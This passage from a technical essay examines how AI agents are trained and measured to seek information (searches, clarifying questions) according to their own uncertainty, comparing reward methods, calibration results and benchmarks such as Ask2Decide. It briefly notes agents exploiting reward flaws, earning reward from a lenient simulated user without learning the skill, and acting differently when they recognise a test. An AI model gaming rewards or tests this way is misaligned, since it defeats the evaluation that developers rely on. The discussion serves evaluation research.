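To identify needless searches, the researchers asked the model the same sub-question without the tool. They also looked for errors in the steps where the model did not search. The share of needless searches fell slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9%, while the error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 30.9% to 34.4%. The reward worked only on a model that could already search, and a model starting from scratch never learned to search effectively.

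This reward is based on the model's confidence in the wording of its query, not its confidence that a search is needed. In the paper's example, the high-confidence query repeats the user's question. A model can become more confident in its wording without learning anything about the limits of its knowledge.

IKEA, another method from 2025, distinguishes more cases. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), a right answer earns a bonus that shrinks with each search. A wrong answer earns nothing without a search and a separate amount after one. If that amount is positive, the model has a reason to search when it is likely to be wrong and not to search when it knows the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) adds that IKEA trains on a balanced mix of questions the model can answer alone and questions that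 need a search. *SAAS* (2026) objects that such methods often lack a unified mechanism for starting and stopping a search.

### Does reward overcome the imitated habit?

Gao expected reward to push an agent towards calibration. However, developers usually start reinforcement learning from a model trained by imitation, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent drifts away from that model. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* notes that this penalty discourages corrections to calibration just as it discourages any other change.

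The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. For a single choice between asking and answering, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty has

odds of asking = odds in the imitated model × e^(net gain from asking / β)

At the shop, the imitated agent asked in 5% of cases, whatever its confidence.

| Confidence | Net gain from asking | Asks, β = 1 | Asks, β = 0.1 | Should ask |
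|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.4 | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 8% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| All cases | | 10% | 47% | 50% |

The agent moves in the right direction with either penalty, but the stronger one keeps it close to its demonstrator's rate. A weak penalty lets the agent reach nearly the right policy, but also lets it exploit any flaw in the reward. Gao therefore doubted that adjusting β would be enough, and suggested looking for a penalty that is small for corrections to calibration and large for other changes.

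No published experiment seems to have varied this penalty and measured how often the agent seeks information. The evidence on the first half of Gao's expectation is mixed. Reinforcement learning on HiL-Bench tasks improved a model's questions. But Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that rewarding only good final answers barely taught a model to ask. After fine-tuning on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions, the model never asked one in testing. Rewarding its final answers then raised the share of ambiguous requests on which it asked to 8.7%. The penalty may have contributed to this low rate, but reinforcement learning also can't reward a question that the model never tries.

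Training on reward can also make a model's answer probabilities unreliable, and a confidence threshold depends on them. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right, and a model gives it that probability. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the model maximizes its reward by choosing A every time. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 100%, although A is no more likely to be right than before. This may also have contributed to GPT-4's loss of calibration, described in the first section. Gao's argument therefore holds for the decision to ask, if the reward includes the right penalties, but not for the probabilities of the answers.

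A developer can repair this by rewarding accurate confidence directly. In RLCR, which Mehul Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model states a confidence q along with its answer and earns

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − (1 if right, 0 if wrong))²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². A model that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 on average by stating 60%, and 0.20 by stating 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The reward makes the model's stated confidence accurate but doesn't train the model to act on it, so the developer still has to set the threshold for asking.

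### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

Li and colleagues' own method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the one for the final answer. The first scores each clarifying question by its counterfactual information gain:

log P(right answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model supplies both probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or 1.39. The second reward, for when to ask, gives the model 0.3 for asking about a request that the dataset labels ambiguous. It subtracts 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

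The main test used questions about financial tables, such as one that asks for a figure without specifying the year. The score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Reward for the answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Answer and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
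| Answer and ambiguity labels | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The labels did the most to make the model ask questions, and the information gain made those questions more useful. But only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, about 61% of the fully trained model's questions were about clear requests. The score doesn't account for the user's time, so we can't tell from it whether those questions were worth asking.

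The labels are also the same for every model, so an agent trained on them learns to ask when annotators found a request ambiguous rather than when it is unsure itself. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with an uncertainty estimate computed from the model's own samples, such as semantic entropy.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, come closer to that. Their reward measures how much a question and its answer shift the current model's belief towards the user's true goal, and it is zero if the model doesn't ask. The small model they trained asked 1.3 questions per task on average, down from 4.2, and the agent it assisted completed 17.8% of tasks instead of 14.9%. The simulated user had to be strict, because if it volunteered information after vague questions, the model could earn the reward without learning to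 ask good questions.

The two methods differ in which model scores the question. When Li and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with the model in training, the model asked questions on only 23% of ambiguous requests and its score fell to 0.607. They attribute this to the reward changing as the model trains. But a frozen copy reflects only what the model knew at the start, so it would keep rewarding the model for looking up facts it has since learned. This matters little for questions about a user's intention, which the model can't learn in advance.

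### Estimating first, then deciding

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, separate the estimate of uncertainty from the decision. Their method has three steps:

1. The model states its confidence that it can answer a question unaided.
2. A correction fitted to questions with known answers converts that figure into a realistic chance of being right.
3. The prompt gives the model the corrected chance and the cost of searching, and the model reasons about whether to search.

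They tested it with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions about obscure facts. A right answer earned 1 point without a search and between 0.1 and 0.65 points after one, depending on the question. The correction cut expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029.

| Policy | Searches | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, with costs stated | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
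| Model decides, with costs and corrected chance | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The corrected chance made the model much more responsive to the cost of a search, but reward improved only slightly. This may be partly because this kind of correction can't separate questions to which the model gave the same confidence.

A second test included reinforcement learning. An agent had to load a data file whose format it could only partly guess from the file's name, and could either test its guess first or run its code immediately. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always tested first, even when running the code carried only a small penalty. An agent that received probabilities for each format from a small predictor varied its approach according to the penalties. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent that always tested first.

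Ding and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model to recalibrate because, over a long training run on one set of questions, memorising the answers is easier. They didn't test this on the factual questions, where none of the models were trained with reinforcement learning.

This method lets the model decide whether to make a call, unlike a controller that uses a probe to force or block calls. It also lets developers change the penalty for a search without retraining. However, they must refit the correction whenever the model's knowledge changes.

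### Labels that go stale

Fine-tuning can avoid the imitation gap if the labels are based on which questions the model itself gets right. R-Tuning, an early method of this kind, had a model answer its training questions, then added a statement to each example that the model was sure if it had answered correctly and unsure if it had not. SMART, from 2025, applied the idea to tools, using examples that teach a model to call a tool only for what it doesn't know.

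Such labels describe the model at one moment, and training then changes what it knows. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters with their method, AKBE, which has the current model attempt each question with and without a search tool throughout training. If any attempt without the tool succeeds, the model trains on one of those successes. If only attempts with the tool succeed, it trains on the successful one with the fewest searches. For comparison, they also trained a version with labels from a frozen copy of a model that had already finished reinforcement learning.

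| Model and questions | Plain reinforcement learning | Frozen labels | Current labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multi-step | 45.4% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, single-step | 55.0% | 55.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step | 43.2% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single-step | 54.0% | 54.1% | 54.6% |

Frozen labels did no worse than plain reinforcement learning, but they lost at least half of the improvement. Chen and colleagues explain that the finished model could answer questions that the model in training could not yet answer, so its labels discouraged searches that were still needed. This is the original imitation gap, with a later version of the same model as the demonstrator. The differences are about a point or less, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

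AKBE counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly even once in eight attempts without the tool. A question the model gets right only 10% of the time therefore has a 57% chance of being labeled known. Cheng and colleagues required every unaided attempt to succeed, so the two methods could give the same question opposite labels. AKBE relies on its examples of necessary searches to offset its lenient labels. Without those examples, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to 43.6%, below plain reinforcement learning.

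Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test between released versions of a model, but the shop's figures can illustrate the possible losses. Suppose a new version of the agent is 98% sure in the 30% of cases where the old one was 80% sure. If it learns from the old version's records, it will keep asking the specialist in those cases and lose 0.4 points each time, or 0.12 points per case overall. If an agent that is only 80% sure in those cases instead copies a stronger agent that is 98% sure, it will skip questions worth 0.5 points each, or 0.15 points per case overall. The developer can reuse the customers' questions from the old records, but has to run the new version on them to find out which ones it should ask the specialist about.

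## Measuring whether an agent's seeking fits its uncertainty

After training, a developer still has to check whether the agent seeks information in the right cases. The easiest check, comparing how often it seeks with how often it needs to, can be misleading, as shown by the counts Cheng and colleagues published for Qwen3-4B on factual questions with a search tool.

| | Searched | Didn't search | Total |
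|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a search | 103 | 153 | 256 |
| Didn't need one | 189 | 372 | 561 |
| Total | 292 | 525 | 817 |

The model needed a search on 31.3% of the questions and searched on 35.7%, so its rate looks about right. But it made the wrong decision on 153 + 189 = 342 questions, or about 42%. If it had searched equally often but picked the questions at random, the expected share of wrong decisions would have been

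0.313 × (1 − 0.357) + (1 − 0.313) × 0.357 = 0.447

which is about 365 questions. The model therefore avoided only 23 of the errors that random choice would produce, a margin small enough to be luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is 1 − 342/365, or 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

A developer can't tell from kappa what to fix. An agent that makes 292 searches when it needs 256 must make at least 36 needless ones, so 36 of its errors come from its search rate. The other 306 come from allocation, because the agent made 153 needless searches in place of 153 necessary ones. The same calculation works for the other models and tasks.

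| Model and task | Wrong decisions | Expected from random choice | Due to rate | Due to allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, facts | 342 of 817 | 365 | 36 | 306 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 252 of 817 | 325 | 8 | 244 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 1,666 of 4,000 | 1,974 | 1,386 | 280 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 1,539 of 4,000 | 1,765 | 869 | 670 |

Qwen3-8B's main problem in arithmetic is that it uses the calculator too often. By contrast, eliminating Qwen3-4B's excess searches would fix at most 36 of its 342 errors.

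Like GPT-5.5 in the tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B searched about as often as was best in hindsight (56% against 51%), but it scored 0.80, while the best choices in hindsight scored 0.88.

### Facts that can change the plan

Counting wrong decisions gives a trivial missed question the same weight as a disastrous one. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which a program calculates how much each question matters. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent has the organisation's records, but only an "operator", played by a person or a language model, knows certain facts about the current day. The operator answers only specific questions, so the agent can't learn everything by asking whether there are any other constraints.

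A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out under the true conditions. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of knowing a hidden fact is its regret:

regret = minₓ max(loss of plan x if the fact doesn't hold, loss of plan x if it does)

An agent that doesn't know the fact has to commit to one plan. The regret is the most the agent can lose with the safest plan available. This regret is zero if the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be.

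In one task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door. In the records, vehicle 1 is due back at 11:40, but today it must return by 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, the regret of not knowing this is 0.353. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important, but the same plan is best with or without that limit, so the regret of not knowing it is zero. Tang and colleagues include such look-alike facts as controls. An agent that asks about everything will learn useful facts and look-alikes at the same rate, while one that thinks about what could change its plan will learn more of the useful ones.

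A fact can affect the outcome and still not be worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, today's price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret of not knowing the price is zero. The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. Once the agent knows all the other hidden facts, the regret of not knowing about vehicle 1 falls from 0.353 to 0.007.

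The researchers tested four models.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Useful facts learned | Look-alike facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable, so most failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes. Each model attempted each task once, so the gap between these two rates is uncertain for any single model. There was no such gap on a group of 17 large tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

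Tang and colleagues judge an agent's questions by its first plan, because the agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after it revised its rejected plans.

A language model played the operator in these tests. To make it realistic, the researchers had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, and fitted the simulated operator's behaviour to their replies.

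Regret is a worst-case measure that ignores how likely a fact is to hold and how much effort asking takes. Some facts that count as useful have a regret of only about 0.003, and a sensible agent might not ask about them. The labels are also the same for every agent. That is reasonable here, because no model could know today's facts without asking, but it wouldn't work for facts that only some models have memorised.

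### What a search adds

*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) directly measured how much searching helped a particular agent. The researchers saved the agent's state just before a decision, then ran it several times from that point, with and without permission to search. When asked where Leonard Nathan was born, the agent answered correctly in one of four runs without searching and in all four with searching.

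Across 1,632 questions, searching raised the chance of a right answer by 5.7 percentage points on average. The benefit varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points, but was very hard to predict. Correcting a model's forecasts of success using past results cut their Brier score by 16%, but 99.9% of this improvement came from better estimates of how likely the agent was to succeed overall, rather than of how much searching would help. None of the corrected forecasts or other predictors based on past results explained even 2% of the variation in benefit, and training some of them on 1,100 questions made little difference.

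An agent with well-calibrated confidence can therefore still search on the wrong questions, such as those it will probably answer incorrectly even after searching.

Ning and colleagues also subtracted half a percentage point of success for every 1,000 tokens of extra computation. With this penalty, an agent that chose an option for each question, based on two trial runs of each option, scored 2.5 points higher than the best fixed policy, but the penalty didn't count the trial runs. In a more realistic test, the agent drafted two answers and searched only if they disagreed. When the penalty included the drafts, this agent scored 1.25 points lower than one that always searched.

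### A proposed procedure

The procedure below combines these methods into a test of whether an agent's seeking fits its own uncertainty. It is a proposal, not an established method.

1. Collect cases from the agent's real work, including many where it should act at once. Set the gain for a right answer, the loss for a wrong one and the charge for seeking.
2. Run the agent repeatedly on each case with no way to seek, then repeatedly with seeking required. Record how often it succeeds each way.
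3. Calculate the net benefit of seeking in each case: (success with seeking − success without) × (gain if right + loss if wrong) − charge.
4. Let the agent decide for itself in further runs, and record how often it seeks.
5. Plot how often it seeks against its error rate without help, then against the net benefit.
6. Compare its total gain with the best possible, and split the shortfall into a part due to rate and a part due to allocation.

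*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) includes a plot much like the first one in step 5, because search totals for a whole dataset don't show whether an agent responds to uncertainty in individual decisions. Its trained agent searched less often than a rival when uncertainty was low, and both searched frequently when it was high. In the plot against net benefit, an ideal agent would always seek when the net benefit is above zero and never when it is below.

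The split in step 6 uses the best gain that any agent could achieve while seeking as often as this one does:

loss from rate = best possible gain − best gain at the agent's rate

loss from allocation = best gain at the agent's rate − the agent's actual gain

The table below applies the procedure to the online shop, with invented numbers. The four kinds of question are equally common. As before, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and asking the specialist loses half a point.

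| Question about | Right alone | Right after asking | Net benefit of asking | Agent asks | Staff ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle warranties | 95% | 100% | −0.25 | 10% | 5% |
| Toaster voltages | 95% | 100% | −0.25 | 50% | 60% |
| Filter sizes | 60% | 100% | 1.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Spare parts | 60% | 100% | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

The best policy is to ask about every filter and spare part, which gains 0.75 points per case on average. The agent asks in 35% of cases. If it asked at that rate but only about filters and parts, it would gain 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.525 points per case. It actually gains about 0.26, so it loses 0.225 points per case by asking too rarely and about 0.26 by asking about the wrong things.

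Step 2 is awkward when the agent seeks information from real people, who won't answer the same question fifty times. A developer could simulate the user instead. Another option is to require the agent to ask in a small random share of real conversations, then compare the results with those of similar conversations where it decided whether to ask.

### Testing what makes an agent seek

A rising curve in the first plot shows that the agent seeks more on questions it tends to get wrong, but some other factor may cause both the seeking and the errors. For example, the agent might search whenever a question is long, and long questions might also be harder. A developer can test for this by changing one factor at a time.

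One test is to supply the missing fact and see whether the agent stops seeking. In Ask2Decide, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked more than four questions per task when the facts were hidden and fewer than 0.1 when the operator gave them all at the start. The agent evidently detected that it had all the facts. A stricter test would supply a single fact and check that only the question about that fact disappears. As a control, the developer would add an irrelevant fact of the same length.

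The developer can also change the stakes or the charge for seeking information. At the shop, for example, cutting the charge for asking to a tenth should raise the confidence the agent needs to act without asking from 90% to 99%. An agent that seeks information out of habit won't change its behaviour. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this by giving models the option to decline questions and raising the penalty for errors. The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty was high enough that they should have declined many.

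An agent may fail this test because it hasn't worked out what the new numbers imply, even if it didn't copy its rate from anyone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that stating the costs barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's choices unless the model also reasoned at length, so a developer should run the test with reasoning switched on.

A further test gives two models the same questions and uses only those that exactly one of them answers correctly. If each model seeks information according to its own uncertainty, it will seek more on the questions that only it gets wrong than on those that only the other gets wrong. Because each model is compared with itself, a general tendency to use tools doesn't affect the result. The test needs many questions. If the models differ on 20% of a set of 1,000, for example, only 200 can be used.

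### Isolating copied habit

None of these tests directly measures how much of its information-seeking an agent copied from people. To find out, a developer can compare cases where the agent's error rate is the same but people's information-seeking habits differ.

In the invented table, the agent is wrong about 5% of kettle warranties and 5% of toaster voltages, yet it asks about voltages five times as often, as the staff do. Its rate of asking is only 10 percentage points higher on topics with a 40% error rate than on topics with a 5% error rate, but 40 points higher on topics the staff often ask about than on topics they seldom ask about. A plot of the agent's asking rate against its error rate alone would rise from 30% to 40%, and a developer might take that for a response to uncertainty.

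Real cases won't pair up so neatly, so a developer would fit a model such as

log-odds of seeking = a + b × net benefit + c × how often people look the topic up

If c is clearly above zero, the agent follows people's habits beyond what its own needs explain. The last term should be the share of people who look something up when the topic arises, because the total number of searches would mostly reflect how popular the topic is.

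Noise in the estimate of the agent's error rate can make c positive even if the agent didn't copy people's habits. Topics that people look up also tend to be hard for models, so when the estimate is rough, people's habits help predict how hard a topic really is. Running each case more times reduces the problem. The developer can also restrict the test to cases the agent gets right in, say, all of 50 runs, where it has little reason to seek information.

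People may also have good reasons for their checking habits. A pharmacist may check children's doses more often because a mistake would do more harm, and a shop assistant may check prices because they change. It would be sensible for an agent to do the same, so the comparison should use topics with similar stakes and equally stable facts.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same customer questions and answers, but have the demonstrator look up warranties in one copy's training records and voltages in the other's. If the copies knew the same facts but looked up different topics, imitation would be the only likely cause. Nobody appears to have published this experiment or the statistical test.

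### Sources of error

The proposed procedure depends on differences between success rates, which are hard to estimate precisely from a few runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of being right both with and without a search, four runs each way give an estimated benefit with a standard error of 35 percentage points. That is larger than the real spread of 21 points that Ning and colleagues found between questions. Reducing the error to 10 points takes 50 runs each way. Ning and colleagues corrected for this noise when they estimated the spread, but such a correction can't make the estimate for a single question precise.

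The number of unaided attempts per question also affects how many questions count as needing a search. Qwen3-4B's search rate of 35.7% would look nine points too high if the labels were based on five attempts, but only three points too high if they were based on fifteen.

Noise inflates the best possible score too. If searching makes no difference and every answer has a 50% chance of being right, choosing the better of two results afterwards still gives a score of 75%. An agent would then seem to have allocated its searches badly, even though no other allocation could have improved its results. The hindsight scores of Wu and colleagues may be too high for this reason. Ning and colleagues avoided the problem by using some runs to choose an action and different runs to score it, and a developer should do the same when calculating the loss from allocation.

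Simulated users can be more helpful than real ones. In Tang and colleagues' study, when an agent proposed a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would correct it in 43% of their replies. An ordinary simulated operator left it out in 7%, so an agent tested with that simulator can more easily guess first and wait to be corrected. A simulated operator fitted to human replies left the fact out in 48%. But the human participants could see the hidden facts, so even the fitted simulator can't show what happens when a user doesn't know the answer.

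An agent may also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test or because the test prompts it to seek information. Ask2Decide, for example, tells agents to ask before planning because their first plan will be scored. Cheng and colleagues found that having models say whether they needed a tool before starting changed whether they called one on 18% to 49% of arithmetic problems and 21% to 35% of factual questions. A developer who wants to measure an agent's confidence should therefore ask for it in a separate copy of the conversation. It also helps to mix incomplete requests with clear ones, and to check that the agent seeks information about as often in the test as it does on similar cases in ordinary use.

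A score that ignores stakes can reward the wrong behaviour even with perfect data. Suppose a request leaves out which appliance the customer owns and which greeting they prefer. A mistake about the appliance could lose 5 points, while the greeting matters by 0.02 points. One agent asks only about the appliance and another only about the greeting. Both have 100% precision and 50% recall, so both get an Ask-F1 of 67%.

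Scores for tool use have the same weakness. In the comparison of 18 models' stated judgments about tools with their actual tool use, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-max passed 96% of the tasks that needed no tool, but its joint score for judging and using tools correctly on those tasks was only 15.5 out of 100. The pass rate ignores needless calls, however wasteful, while the joint score penalises them even if they waste almost nothing.

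A single measure of calibration can also hide errors that matter. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's confidence that a call is warranted and its confidence in its final answer can be wrong in opposite directions. For example, an agent might be too sure that it needs to search but not sure enough of the answer it then gives. Correcting both in the same direction would make one worse, so a developer has to measure them separately and set a threshold for each.
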